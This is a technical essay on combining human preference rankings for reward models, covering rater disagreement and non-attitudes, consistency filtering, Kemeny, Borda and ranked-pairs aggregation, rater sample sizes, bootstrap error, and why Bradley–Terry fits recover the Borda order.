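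The exponent comes from how many comparisons by the same rater have to be considered together. Suppose half the raters on a panel report the ranking BAC and half report the reverse, CAB. The panel splits 50–50 on each pair of responses, as it would if everyone ranked at random. Considering two comparisons per rater together reveals the groups, because everyone who puts B above A also puts A above C. In general, Mao and Wu show that considering ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 1 comparisons by the same rater together is enough to identify k groups, and that considering fewer can fail.

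Anonymous pairwise data break these links, which is why they do worse than rankings of the same responses. Keeping a rater ID takes almost no effort and restores some of them. Ding, Ishwar and Saligrama (2015), in *Learning Mixed Membership Mallows Models from pairwise comparisons*, recover the shared central orders from as few as two comparisons per rater, provided there are many raters. They adapt a method for finding topics in text, treating raters as documents and comparisons as words. The method requires each group to have at least one pair that it orders one way and the other groups almost always order the other way. They show that such pairs nearly always exist when there are many items and few groups. Preference datasets rarely have many items to compare, because each prompt has its own handful of responses.

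Another remedy is to ask raters about three responses at once. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) that DPO needs these three-way comparisons when the developer doesn't know which type each rater belongs to. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) reaches a similar result for a model in which a rater who values one response highly also tends to value certain others. Asking which of three responses is best can reveal those correlations, which pairwise comparisons can't.

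### Answers with no preference behind them

People sometimes answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers, which he called *non-attitudes*. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that preference data contain many non-attitudes, and that developers should find out whether an answer expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with others.

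The scheme places answers on a spectrum. At one end are non-attitudes, which carry no information about what the rater values. In the middle are constructed preferences, judgements the rater makes up on the spot from whatever is salient. These carry some information but may change with the context. At the other end are genuine preferences, which stay stable over time and when the question is reworded. Measurement artifacts, such as a high score from someone who misread the task, have a separate category.

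In all the proposed diagnostics, the developer asks a rater an equivalent question twice. The developer can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of the responses, or use different items that involve the same value. None of these methods detects a rater who consistently interprets the question differently from other raters. If one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive, both can pass every test while answering different questions.

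Ghafouri and colleagues apply the first two diagnostics to existing data. In PRISM, a collection of people's scores for model responses, they found 44 cases in which a rater gave the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they selected only inconsistent ratings, these figures don't estimate how common non-attitudes are in the dataset. The classification also relies on their judgement about which exchanges a person could have a preference about.

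It is unclear how often PRISM raters contradict themselves. The main analysis found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (20 percent), while a robustness check at the same similarity threshold found about 24,000 out of 44,000 (55 percent).

For the other dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 raters each scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. On these, 29 percent of raters' paired scores differed by more than 15 points and 17 percent by more than 30. One rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. Three pairs are a small sample, but raters whose scores shifted this much are very unlikely to have had a settled view of the request.

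### What filtering removes

Two of the paper's figures overstate the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters. The paper reports that the filter flips the majority harm label for 18.6 percent of the *PluriHarms* prompts and moves mean ratings by 13.2 points.

The 13.2-point gap is between the more consistent half of the raters, who gave higher harm scores, and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about half as much, or 6.6 points. To label each prompt, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether it scored above 50. Using only the more consistent raters flipped the labels of 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3 percent, and using only the less consistent ones flipped 11. The headline figure is the sum of the two. *PluriHarms* also oversamples borderline prompts, where a small shift is enough to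 flip a label, so an ordinary safety dataset would probably show fewer flips.

An 11 percent change is still large enough to matter, and it goes mostly in one direction. Raters with high inconsistency scores were more permissive, with a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable answers bias the data towards permissiveness. But the filter may also remove people who sincerely hold a more permissive view.

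The way *PluriHarms* measures inconsistency creates a serious risk of mistaking real disagreement for rater error. For each rater, it divides the variance of the scores within a harm theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variance expected from a random selection of the same rater's scores. It doesn't use repeated answers to the same prompt. Suppose a theme contains one mild prompt and one severe prompt. A rater who considers the whole subject dangerous scores both 90, while a rater who judges each request by its severity scores them 20 and 90. The second rater will tend to look less consistent, even if each would give exactly the same scores next week. The prompts in *PluriHarms* vary in severity by design, so this could happen often.

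Ghafouri and colleagues find that demographic and psychological traits barely predict inconsistency, so the filter probably doesn't remove an entire social group. But it could still remove people who share a minority opinion, since they needn't belong to the same demographic group.

Filtering on true repeats is safer, though it can also remove a minority. In the running example, the 40 raters who report ACB pass any repeat test if they always give that order. But suppose the other 60 repeat their choice between A and B 95 percent of the time and the 40 repeat theirs 75 percent of the time, perhaps because they see less difference between the two. A 90 percent cutoff would then turn a 60–40 split into near unanimity for B by removing raters whose preference is weaker but real. To avoid this, a developer can judge raters' reliability only on prompts with an obvious answer and compare the profile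 before and after filtering. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that whether any of this produces a better reward model is an open question.

### Consistency filters for model judges

Filtering on consistency makes more sense when the rater is a single model, because there are no groups of raters whose views the filter could remove. In *Are You Sure?*, Devine (2024) had GPT-4 rank seven responses to each of 2,714 prompts five times, shuffling the responses each time. Only 8.4 percent of top-ranked responses came first in all five rankings. Devine scored each prompt by how well its five rankings agreed, then trained one model on all the prompts and others on the most consistent quarter, half and three-quarters. In five of six languages, the model trained on the most consistent half did at least as well as the one trained on all the prompts.

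Some of the gain may come from choosing easier comparisons. Devine suggests that GPT-4 was inconsistent mainly when the responses were about equally good, and such pairs are of little use for training. The evaluation also used a GPT-4 model to score the results, so it may have favored the same kinds of responses as the judge did. A judge can also be consistently wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares two model judges with nine human raters whose scores correlated at 0.97 on average. Because the raters agreed so closely, noise in their scores can explain little of any difference between them and a judge, however consistent the judge is.

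Applying the same filter across human raters would be a mistake. Devine's measure, Kendall's W, runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. The profile of 60 BAC and 40 ACB scores 0.28, so the filter would probably discard the prompt as unreliable even if every rater were consistent.

### How much disagreement is stable in practice

Few studies measure rater error directly, because most datasets don't include repeat judgments by the same person. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters compared the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart. Choices that they had first marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers used only those marked "much better" to test their models. This suggests that much of the disagreement on close pairs is fleeting, but ten people are too few for a precise estimate.

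*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) instead suggests real disagreement, in judgements of how similar two responses are. Raters who saw a pair again, after a delay and in reverse order, gave the same score for similarity of meaning in 19 of 24 cases, and the other five scores moved by one point on a five-point scale. But different raters often disagreed about meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. We would expect this combination if people apply different standards. However, the study measured similarity rather than preference, and 24 repeats is again a small number.

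Split-half checks are more common and easy to misread. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in model responses, repeatedly split its data into random halves and found that aggregate preferences in the two halves correlated at about 0.97. The aggregate is therefore reproducible, but individual raters may still be unstable. If everyone in a large panel picked B with probability 0.6, the two halves would also give nearly the same result.

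Another approach is to measure how well raters' backgrounds explain the variation in ratings. In *PluriHarms*, demographic and psychological traits account for 2.3 percent of the variance in harm scores, or 6.9 percent when the model lets traits interact, while features of the prompts account for 27 percent. Li and colleagues point out that the study's design limits the 2.3 percent figure, because most of the variation is between prompts. How much backgrounds explain also depends on the task. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares five datasets, including one on toxicity and one on chatbot safety with similarly low agreement between raters (alphas of 0.27 and 0.24). Demographics, especially age, predict the toxicity ratings well, but they predict the safety ratings poorly.

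Even when demographics explain little of the disagreement among raters, the rest may still be real, because two people of the same age, sex and politics can have lasting differences about what is harmful. Group differences can show that some disagreement is systematic, but measuring how much of the disagreement is stable requires asking the same raters to judge the same items again.

Disagreement that persists when raters repeat a task can still be error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two raters who twice judge a true claim, that vitamin D deficiency raises the risk of bone fractures. The rater with medical knowledge marks it true both times, and the one without marks it false both times. The paper's framework separates such persistent differences between raters from lapses on a particular occasion. Whether a task has one truth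 for everyone or a different one for each rater is treated as a further question.

### A procedure

A developer can put most of this into practice without great expense.

1. Before collecting anything, decide whether the prompt has an answer that someone could check. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, distinguish tasks with an observable answer, such as counting words, from those that guidelines can define but that still leave some ambiguity, and from those that draw on a rater's own beliefs, such as identifying sexist language. Stricter guidelines help with the first two but can produce empty agreement on the third. They cite a study whose detailed coding rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as an action crime show.
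2. Record who gave each answer, have raters rank at least three responses, and let them declare a tie or decline to judge.
3. Repeat 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a different session where possible and at least 20 other items in between. For 10,000 judgements at 50 cents each, repeating 5 percent adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.
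4. Reword some items without changing their meaning, and include some with an obvious answer to show which raters are careless.
5. Compare how often raters contradict themselves with how often they contradict one another. Then fit a single Mallows model. If it fails, fit two groups, using the repeats to estimate φ, and test the result on rankings left out of the fit. Adding groups always improves the fit to the original data.

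The results justify different actions:

| Result | What the developer can reasonably do |
|---|---|
| Raters contradict themselves almost as often as one another, and one Mallows model fits | Treat the split as error, use the Kemeny ranking as an estimate of a shared order, and add raters to sharpen it |
| Raters repeat themselves, and two groups fit much better than one | Train on a compromise and call it that, or keep an order for each group |
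| Raters repeat themselves, but outside evidence shows that one group is wrong | Correct the labels, even if that group is the majority |
| Many raters declare ties or decline to judge | Drop the pair, or generate responses that differ more |
| Answers change with the wording | Rewrite the question and collect again |

Many results will fall between the first two rows. If different raters disagree 48 percent of the time and individual raters contradict themselves 20 percent of the time, the gap is 28 points, so about 58 percent of the disagreement is stable. That figure describes the panel as a whole, because 20 repeats per rater are too few to reliably tell which raters have a settled view. The developer can still use the panel figure to decide whether to spend more on additional raters, who reduce the error in a single ranking, or on a training method that keeps more than one ranking.

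## Computing the consensus and its sampling error

Borda, Kemeny and ranked pairs all use the same table, which shows how many raters put each response above each of the others. Of the 100 raters, 60 put B above A, 60 put B above C and 100 put A above C. Computing an order from these counts takes a fraction of a second for the handful of responses in a typical preference dataset, but getting enough raters to make the order reliable is usually harder.

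### From counts to an order

Computing the Borda ranking takes only addition and a sort. A response's Borda count is the sum of its entries in the table, so A gets 40 + 100, B gets 60 + 60 and C gets 0 + 40.

The simplest way to find the Kemeny ranking is to try every order and choose the one that reverses the fewest judgements. Four responses have 24 possible orders and eight have 40,320, which is still trivial for a computer, but fifteen have more than a trillion. Often no search is necessary. If no pair ties and the majorities contain no cycle, the order that follows every majority is the Kemeny ranking, because no other order does better on any pair.

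When there is a cycle and too many orders to try, dynamic programming shortens the search by first finding the best order of every subset. The best order ending in a given response is the best order of the others followed by that response. This adds one reversed judgement for each time a rater put that response above one of the others. In the running example, the best order of A and B is BA, which reverses 40 judgements. Placing C below them reverses 40 more, for a total of 80. The best order ending in B reverses 120 and the best ending in A reverses 180, so the consensus is BAC. Twenty responses have about a million subsets, compared with 2.4 billion billion orders. For larger sets, developers can use an integer-programming solver, with a yes-or-no variable for whether each response ranks above each other response and a constraint on every three responses that rules out a cycle.

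These methods still become slow with enough responses. Computing a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, therefore use Borda as a substitute when ranking language systems across many tasks. They cite a proof that the Borda order's total Kendall distance is at most five times the Kemeny ranking's. This guarantee is weak, because if the Kemeny ranking reverses a fifth of all judgements, the bound allows Borda to reverse all of them. In the running example, Kemeny reverses 80 of 300 judgements and Borda reverses 100, a ratio of 1.25.

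*Optimal Learning for Mallows Block Model* (Busa-Fekete, Fotakis and colleagues, 2019) lists better approximations, which run in polynomial time and come as close to the optimum as the user likes. It also lists exact searches that use the fact that rankings cluster around one order. But approximation is unnecessary with four to eight responses per prompt.

Ranked pairs avoids the search. It accepts or rejects each majority in turn, from the widest to the narrowest. It then ranks first the response that no accepted preference places below another, removes that response, and repeats. In Condorcet's cycle among 60 raters, it accepts b over c (42 raters) and c over a (35), then rejects a over b (33). The result is bca, the same as Kemeny's. The two rules can differ when there are four or more responses, but with three they always agree, apart from ties, because both overrule the weakest majority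 in the cycle.

### Ties and partial rankings

Kemeny and ranked pairs can handle a partial ranking by counting only the pairs that the rater ordered. *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity* (Zhang and Chen, 2025) builds an estimator on this principle. The estimator picks the order that maximises the number of agreeing judgements minus the number of disagreeing ones, and ties and unseen pairs count as neither. It is the same as Kemeny on complete rankings without ties, and it is just as hard to compute.

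This treatment discards the number of ties. If ten raters prefer x, five prefer y and 85 call it a tie, x ranks above y exactly as it would if only the fifteen raters with a preference had compared them. A developer should therefore record the number of ties with the order. Ranked pairs also needs a definition of "lopsided" when different numbers of raters compared each pair, because the winner of a 3–0 result has a larger share of the votes than the winner of a 60–40 result but a smaller lead.

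Partial rankings cause more trouble for Borda. Tied responses can split the points for the positions they share, but a response that appears in few rankings gets few points however good it is. Dividing by the number of comparisons fixes that, but then a response that happened to be compared with weak ones gets an inflated average.

### What each rule guarantees

| Property | Borda | Kemeny | Ranked pairs |
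|---|---|---|---|
| A Condorcet winner always comes first | No | Yes | Yes |
| If two panels produce the same order, so does the combined panel | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adding a near-duplicate cannot hand the win to some other response | No | No | Yes, apart from ties |

Caragiannis and colleagues prove a stronger result for Kemeny and ranked pairs than the one in the first row. When the pairwise majorities form a complete order, both rules return that order. Borda has a weaker guarantee. It can rank a Condorcet winner below first, as it does with B, but never last, because a response that wins every pairwise vote has an above-average Borda count.

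The second row distinguishes Kemeny from the other rules. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that Kemeny is the only rule that treats all responses alike, satisfies the condition on combined panels (in a form that allows for ties), and never places a response directly above one that beats it by a majority. Kemeny has the last property because swapping two such neighbours would lower the total distance without changing the order of any other pair. The theorem does not show that these properties are desirable if the estimand is, say, average utility.

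For training data, I would expect—no theorem needed—the third row to matter most in practice.

A model that generates several responses to one prompt often produces near-duplicates, which raters rank next to each other. Suppose the running example also includes B′, a paraphrase of B that every rater places directly below B. The rankings become BB′AC and ACBB′, and the Borda counts are 220 for B, 180 for A, 120 for B′ and 80 for C. B now beats A, although every rater still ranks A and B in the same order as before.

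Near-duplicates can change Kemeny's winner only when the majority preferences form a cycle. In Condorcet's example, bca reverses 76 judgements and abc reverses 80, so b wins. If every rater places a copy of b directly below b, each judgement between b and another response counts twice. The order with b and its copy first then reverses 127 judgements, while the order with a first reverses 125, so a wins. Ranked pairs still puts b first. Nicolaus Tideman, the economist who devised ranked pairs, made resistance to such copies a criterion for voting rules. Developers who prefer Borda or Kemeny can remove near-duplicates before raters see them.

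It is less clear how much the choice of rule matters on real rankings. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) merged six language models' rankings of one another's answers to each question and compared the results with a ranking from human votes. Kemeny had the highest average Pearson correlation, at 0.37, against 0.34 for Copeland and 0.30 for Borda. By Kendall correlation, Kemeny had 0.36 and Borda 0.35, and a different rule scored slightly higher than both. The correlations varied far more between questions than between rules. The study tested evaluation methods and did not train a model on the merged rankings.

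### Two merged training sets

OpenAssistant, a volunteer project from 2023, is an early public example of merging rankings for training. Its published settings required three rankings for each reply. Kilcher and colleagues merged the rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs, then trained a reward model on every pair of replies in the merged order. A 2–1 preference therefore counted as much as a unanimous one.

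The project's guidelines told volunteers to rank replies by accuracy and helpfulness, not by personal beliefs. That fits the idea that replies have a true order, which volunteers judge with some error, yet the paper justifies merging their rankings by the high variance in human preferences. Reinforcement learning with the resulting reward models improved some benchmark scores but not others. Kilcher and colleagues suspect the results were mixed partly because volunteers had ranked replies written by people instead of the model's own, so the results are little evidence for or against ranked pairs.

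In RewardAnything (2025), four language models ranked the responses and also scored each one from 1 to 5 for how well it followed a stated principle. Yu and colleagues searched each model's ranking for the longest chain of responses in which enough of the four models supported the order of every pair. The longest chain across the four rankings became the core of the target order. Humans checked the benchmark but not the roughly 4,000 lists used for training.

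The published pseudocode is looser than that description. It checks agreement only between neighbours in the chain, so x may rank above z with only two supporters even when x above y and y above z have three each. It puts responses left out of the chain at the bottom.

Suppose two of the four models report BAC and two report ACB. As with the 100 raters, the chain is only AC. B goes last, so the target is ACB. This puts B, which half the models rank first, below C, which every model ranks below A. The pseudocode also copies all its scores from the model whose ranking supplied the chain. If that model reported BAC, B has the highest score but the lowest rank in the same training example. Leaving disputed responses out of the target would be safer.

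### How many raters are enough

Suppose 60 percent of a large population prefers B to A. If a developer asks five people, a majority of them will prefer A 32 percent of the time. With three raters, the number OpenAssistant required, this happens 35 percent of the time.

Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average strays from its expected value, gives an estimate of the number of raters needed. The chance that n raters produce the wrong majority is at most e^(−2n × 0.1²), where 0.1 is the distance from 60 percent to an even split. Setting this to 5 percent gives about 150 raters. The inequality overestimates the number needed, and an exact calculation gives fewer than 70. Either number is far more than most developers collect for one prompt.

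A whole order has more pairs to get right. Under a Mallows model, a rater orders two neighbours in the true order correctly with probability 1/(1 + φ), and responses further apart more often than that. Five responses make ten pairs. A *union bound* adds up the chances of an error on each pair, so a total of at most 5 percent requires

10 × e^(−nδ²/2) ≤ 0.05, where δ = (1 − φ)/(1 + φ)

This gives 58 raters at φ = 0.4, where raters order neighbouring items correctly 71 percent of the time, and about 860 at φ = 0.8, where they do so 56 percent of the time. These figures are also cautious, because pairs further apart are seldom misordered. Counting only the four neighbouring pairs and using more exact probabilities lowers them to about 25 and 400.

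The number of raters needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of responses. With 50 responses instead of five, the union bound at φ = 0.4 rises from 58 raters to 110. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that this logarithmic rate holds for every rule that follows a complete majority order, including Kemeny and ranked pairs, and that no rule can improve on it. To prove the limit, they compare the true order with the m − 1 orders that differ from it by one swap of neighbours. A single ranking is at most 1/φ times as likely under the true order as under one of these alternatives, so n rankings together are at most (1/φ)^n times as likely, and a rule must exclude all m − 1 alternatives. For five responses and 5 percent error, any rule needs at least 5 raters at φ = 0.4 and 20 at φ = 0.8.

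For Borda, they prove only an upper limit on the number of raters needed, which grows roughly with the square of the number of responses, so Borda may need fewer. Ranking responses by first places alone can require a number of raters that grows exponentially with the number of responses. With eight responses and φ = 0.4, only about one rater in 400 puts the second-worst response first, and about one in 1,000 puts the worst first. Telling those two apart by first places would take thousands of raters, so a developer who asks people only for their favourite response can't expect a reliable order among the lower-ranked ones.

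Using any of these numbers requires a value for φ. Busa-Fekete and colleagues show that φ is relatively easy to estimate once the central order is known, and that the error shrinks as either the number of rankings or their length grows.

Incomplete rankings spread the same work over more people. Fotakis, Kalavasis and Stavropoulos (2020), in *Aggregating Incomplete and Noisy Rankings*, show that what matters is how many raters compare each pair. If every pair appears in only a tenth of the rankings, the developer needs ten times as many raters. For the five responses at φ = 0.4:

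| Each rater ranks | Share of raters who see a given pair | Raters needed | Total comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 100% | 58 | 580 |
| Three of the five | 30% | about 193 | about 580 |
| Two of the five | 10% | 580 | 580 |

In their model, raters who see only the best and worst responses confuse them as often as they would two responses ranked next to each other, which is probably too pessimistic. The model also fixes in advance which responses each rater sees. If raters instead skip the responses they dislike, collecting more rankings won't remove the resulting bias.

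All these figures assume one true order. Zhang and Chen relax the Mallows model considerably by letting raters differ in accuracy and in which responses they see. Their estimator still comes close to the best possible error rate in some settings, but they require every rater to be more likely than not to order each pair correctly. The running example violates even this condition, because 40 raters consistently reverse two of the pairs.

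### Resampling the raters

The *bootstrap* estimates sampling error without assuming a true order. It treats the panel as a stand-in for the population and draws new panels from it:

1. Draw as many raters as the panel has, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep all of each rater's rankings together.
2. Compute the consensus again from the new panel.
3. Repeat about 1,000 times.
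4. For every pair, record how often each response came out above the other.

For the 100 raters, the results can be worked out exactly:

| Pair | Raters who agree | Resamples that agree under Kemeny | Resamples that agree under Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B over C | 60% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| B over A | 60% | 97% | 9% |

Kemeny puts B above A in 97 percent of resamples, but Borda puts A above B in 91 percent. Both results look fairly secure, yet they contradict each other. The bootstrap measures how much each result depends on who happened to be on the panel, but it can't show which rule to use.

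Resampling individual comparisons instead of raters understates the sampling error. A rater who puts B above A in this profile always puts B above C as well, so the two judgements aren't independent. If a developer resamples each pair's 100 comparisons separately, Borda puts B above A in only about 3 percent of resamples instead of 9. The problem is worse across a whole dataset when a few people make a large share of the contributions, as a small number of volunteers did in OpenAssistant.

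The bootstrap also fails on very small panels. If all five raters prefer B, every resample will too, so the estimated error is zero, even though a population split 60–40 in favor of B would produce such a panel about 8 percent of the time. With three to five raters per prompt, it makes more sense to resample raters across the whole dataset and measure the effect on the trained reward model than to estimate an error for each prompt's ranking.

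If the panel is large enough, a developer can report both percentages for each pair and mark any pair below a chosen level, such as 95 percent of resamples, as unresolved. Under Borda, this would leave the order of A and B unresolved and keep A over C and B over C. The developer can then leave the unresolved pair out of training instead of labeling it with a guess.

### A stable order with little agreement

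The percentage of raters who agree with a consensus ranking and the percentage of resamples that reproduce it can differ greatly when there are many rankings. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, for example, GPT-5.2 ranked five models' answers to 3,000 questions five times per question, producing 15,000 rankings. The paper fits a Mallows model to these rankings by trying all 120 possible orders, then refits it to 1,000 bootstrap samples. All 1,000 refits gave the same consensus.

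Yet the third-place model beat the fourth-place model in only 52 percent of the rankings, and the first-place model beat the fourth in 62 percent. The paper reports a φ of 0.219, which matches these win rates only if φ is the coefficient of d in e^(−φd). That corresponds to a dispersion of about 0.80 on the scale used here. A Mallows model with that dispersion produces its own central order only about once in 44 rankings, compared with once in 120 if every order were equally likely. The consensus was stable because 15,000 rankings are enough to detect a very slight preference.

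Most of the variation was between questions. On any one question, the five rankings agreed on about 89 percent of pairs, so they were far from independent. But the refits resampled rankings individually, which understates the error. For the 52 percent figure, the paper does resample whole questions, and gets an interval of 50.6 to 53.4 percent. Judging by that interval, the third and fourth models would swap places in two or three of every 1,000 resamples, so resampling whole questions in the refits would have left the order almost unchanged.

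This order was used to compare models that had already been trained, not as a training target, and a slight average lead is reasonable to report in such a comparison. A developer who turned the order into preference labels would train a reward model to treat the third model's answers as better than the fourth's, even though they lose in nearly half the rankings. Every ranking came from GPT-5.2, so resampling can't show whether other raters would have put the five models in the same order.

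## Finding out what a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons estimates

A reward model fitted to comparisons pooled from all the raters can rank the responses in Borda order. A little calculus shows why this happens and when it doesn't.

### Why the fitted order is the Borda order

Write p(x, y) for the share of raters who prefer x to y, r(x) for the score of x, and σ(t) for 1/(1 + e^−t), the Bradley–Terry probability that a response with a lead of t wins. The loss for one pair is

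−p(x, y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) − p(y, x) log σ(r(y) − r(x))

and fitting the model means choosing the scores that minimise the sum over all pairs. Suppose that raters compare every pair equally often, that there are enough comparisons for sampling error to vanish, and that the reward model can give each response any score.

At the minimum, a tiny change in any one score leaves the total loss unchanged. Differentiating with respect to r(x) turns this into one equation for each response x:

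sum over y of σ(r(x) − r(y)) = sum over y of p(x, y)

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for x if x meets every other response once, and the right side is the average number x actually wins. The fitted model therefore predicts every response's total correctly, though its prediction for every individual pair can be wrong.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the resulting order is the Borda order. The argument takes three steps:

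1. Suppose x scores higher than y. Against any third response, the model predicts more wins for x than for y, because σ rises with the lead.
2. When x meets y, the model gives x more than half the wins and y less than half. The predicted total for x is therefore higher.
3. Predicted totals equal actual totals, so x has the higher actual total too. That total is its Borda count divided by the number of raters.

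By the same reasoning, equal scores mean equal totals, so the two orders match exactly.

The proof still works if the developer adds a penalty on large scores, λ/2 times the sum of their squares. The penalty adds λr(x) to the left side of the equation, and this term also rises with the score. Some penalty is often necessary because raising the score of a response that wins every comparison always lowers the loss. Without a penalty, that score keeps growing for as long as training continues.

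For the 100 raters, with C's score set to 0, A scores 1.55 and B scores 1.24. A leads by about 0.3, although 60 percent of raters prefer B.

| Pair | Raters who agree | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 40% | 58% |
| A over C | 100% | 82% |
| B over C | 60% | 78% |

Every prediction is off by 18 points, and adding raters wouldn't reduce the error. A's predicted total wins must match its observed total, so if the model predicts too few wins for A over C, it must predict too many for A over B. Anyone who reads the score gap as a preference probability will conclude that most raters prefer A to B.

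Pooled comparisons also limit which other rules a developer could fit. If two raters rank three responses, every pair splits evenly when their rankings are BAC and CAB, and also when they are ABC and CBA. But B and C each get a first place in the first case, while A and C do in the second. Because the pairwise shares are the same in both cases, no method that uses only those shares can rank responses by first places. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda is the only rule based on positions that can be computed from pairwise shares. Copeland's rule, which uses majorities instead of positions, can also be computed from them.

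### When the order also follows average utility

The fitted order is also the order by average utility if raters' departures from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each. Under this condition, given earlier, if x has a higher average utility than y, its utilities have the same distribution as y's, shifted upwards. So x beats any third response more often than y does, and beats y more than half the time. This gives x the higher win rate and so, by the Borda result, the higher score.

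Siththaranjan and colleagues also test a case that breaks the condition. The options are the numbers from 0 to 1. Every rater values an option below 0.8 at its own number. At 0.8 and above, half the raters value an option at twice its number and the other half value it at zero. An option's average utility therefore always equals its number, so option 1 has the highest. The fitted scores followed the Borda count instead. An option just below 0.8 wins about 90 percent of its comparisons, while option 1 wins about 55 percent, because half the raters value it at zero. Whether this is a fault depends on the estimand, but it would be wrong to describe the fitted scores as average utility.

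Pooling can combine comparisons made under different instructions, as well as comparisons made by different people. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, raters made some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite objective, so that the prompt wouldn't reveal which objective a label reflected. They then tested reward models on 187 pairs of responses, each with one safe and one harmful response, to jailbreak prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful help.

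| Comparisons used for fitting | Scores the harmful response higher | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

They attribute the 25 percent to Borda-style merging. If the harmful response is always preferred for helpfulness and never for harmlessness, direct comparisons between the two responses split evenly, and their order depends on how each compares with the other responses in the pool. This explanation is plausible, but some of the 25 percent may be ordinary error, because the reward models were small and GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels only 63 percent of the time when it judged by the same objective.

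### The order depends on which pairs raters compared

The Borda result assumes that raters compare every pair equally often. Suppose instead that for every k comparisons of A with B, they compare A with C once and B with C once. A and B still face the same opponents equally often, so the three-step argument still applies to these two. A wins 0.4k + 1 comparisons and B wins 0.6k + 0.6, and these totals are equal when k is 2.

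| Comparisons of A with B per comparison of each other pair | Fitted result |
|---|---|
| 1 | A leads B by 0.31 |
| 2 | A and B tie |
| 4 | B leads A by 0.19 |
| 10 | B leads A by 0.31 |

As k grows without limit, B's lead approaches 0.41, the gap that matches a 60–40 split exactly. Every row in this table assumes the same rater preferences and unlimited data.

Leaving a pair out altogether has larger effects. If nobody compares B with C, the order is BAC. If nobody compares A with B, A wins all its comparisons, so its score grows without limit and the order is ABC. If nobody compares A with C, the model puts B first and gives A and C the same score, because each loses to B by 60 to 40, even though all 100 raters prefer A to C.

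With four responses, the fit can even reverse a unanimous preference. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank them ACDB, DBAC and BACD, from best to worst. Everyone prefers A to C, while two thirds prefer C to D, two thirds D to B, and two thirds B to A. If raters compare only the last three pairs, the Bradley–Terry model matches all three proportions exactly by scoring C 0.69 above D, D 0.69 above B, and B 0.69 above A. C's score is then 2.08 higher than A's, so the model predicts that 89 percent of raters prefer C to A, when in fact none do.

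Few developers choose k on purpose. They often draw two responses from a language model and ask a rater to compare them, so more common responses appear in more pairs. If the two draws are independent, a version of the three-step argument shows that the fitted reward model ranks responses by their average win rate against the language model's own output. The earlier threshold therefore applies. If the language model produces A and B equally often, A ranks first only while C makes up more than a fifth of the output. If training makes C rarer than that, a reward model fitted to the next round of comparisons will rank B first. A developer who sees the order change between rounds might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the raters had changed.

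The developer can partly correct this by dividing the weight of each comparison by the number of comparisons of that pair, which makes every pair count equally and restores the Borda order. This doesn't work for pairs that nobody compared, and it gives a lot of influence to pairs with only one or two labels. Comparing the fits with and without the weights is still a useful check. If the Bradley–Terry model were true, one set of scores would match every pair, and the weights would make no difference beyond sampling error. If the order changes by more than that, the unweighted order partly reflects how the developer collected the data.

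### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, analyse what happens when the developer replaces all the labels for a pair with a single majority label. In the equation for x, each p(x, y) becomes 1 if most raters prefer x and 0 if most prefer y. The right side then equals the number of pairwise majority votes that x wins. The rest of the three steps stays the same, so the fitted order is the Copeland order. A Condorcet winner wins all of its majority votes, so it always comes first. For the 100 raters, the fitted order is BAC.

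Majority labels also remove most of the dependence on pair sampling. If the majorities contain no cycle, one order agrees with every label. Spreading the scores further apart in that order pushes the loss towards zero, while any other order contradicts at least one label, which keeps the loss from approaching zero. The best fit is therefore the majority order, even if some pairs appear in the data far more often than others. But a penalty on large scores makes the fit more sensitive to pair sampling. With a very strong penalty, A scores higher than B once the data contain more than three times as many comparisons of A with C as of each other pair.

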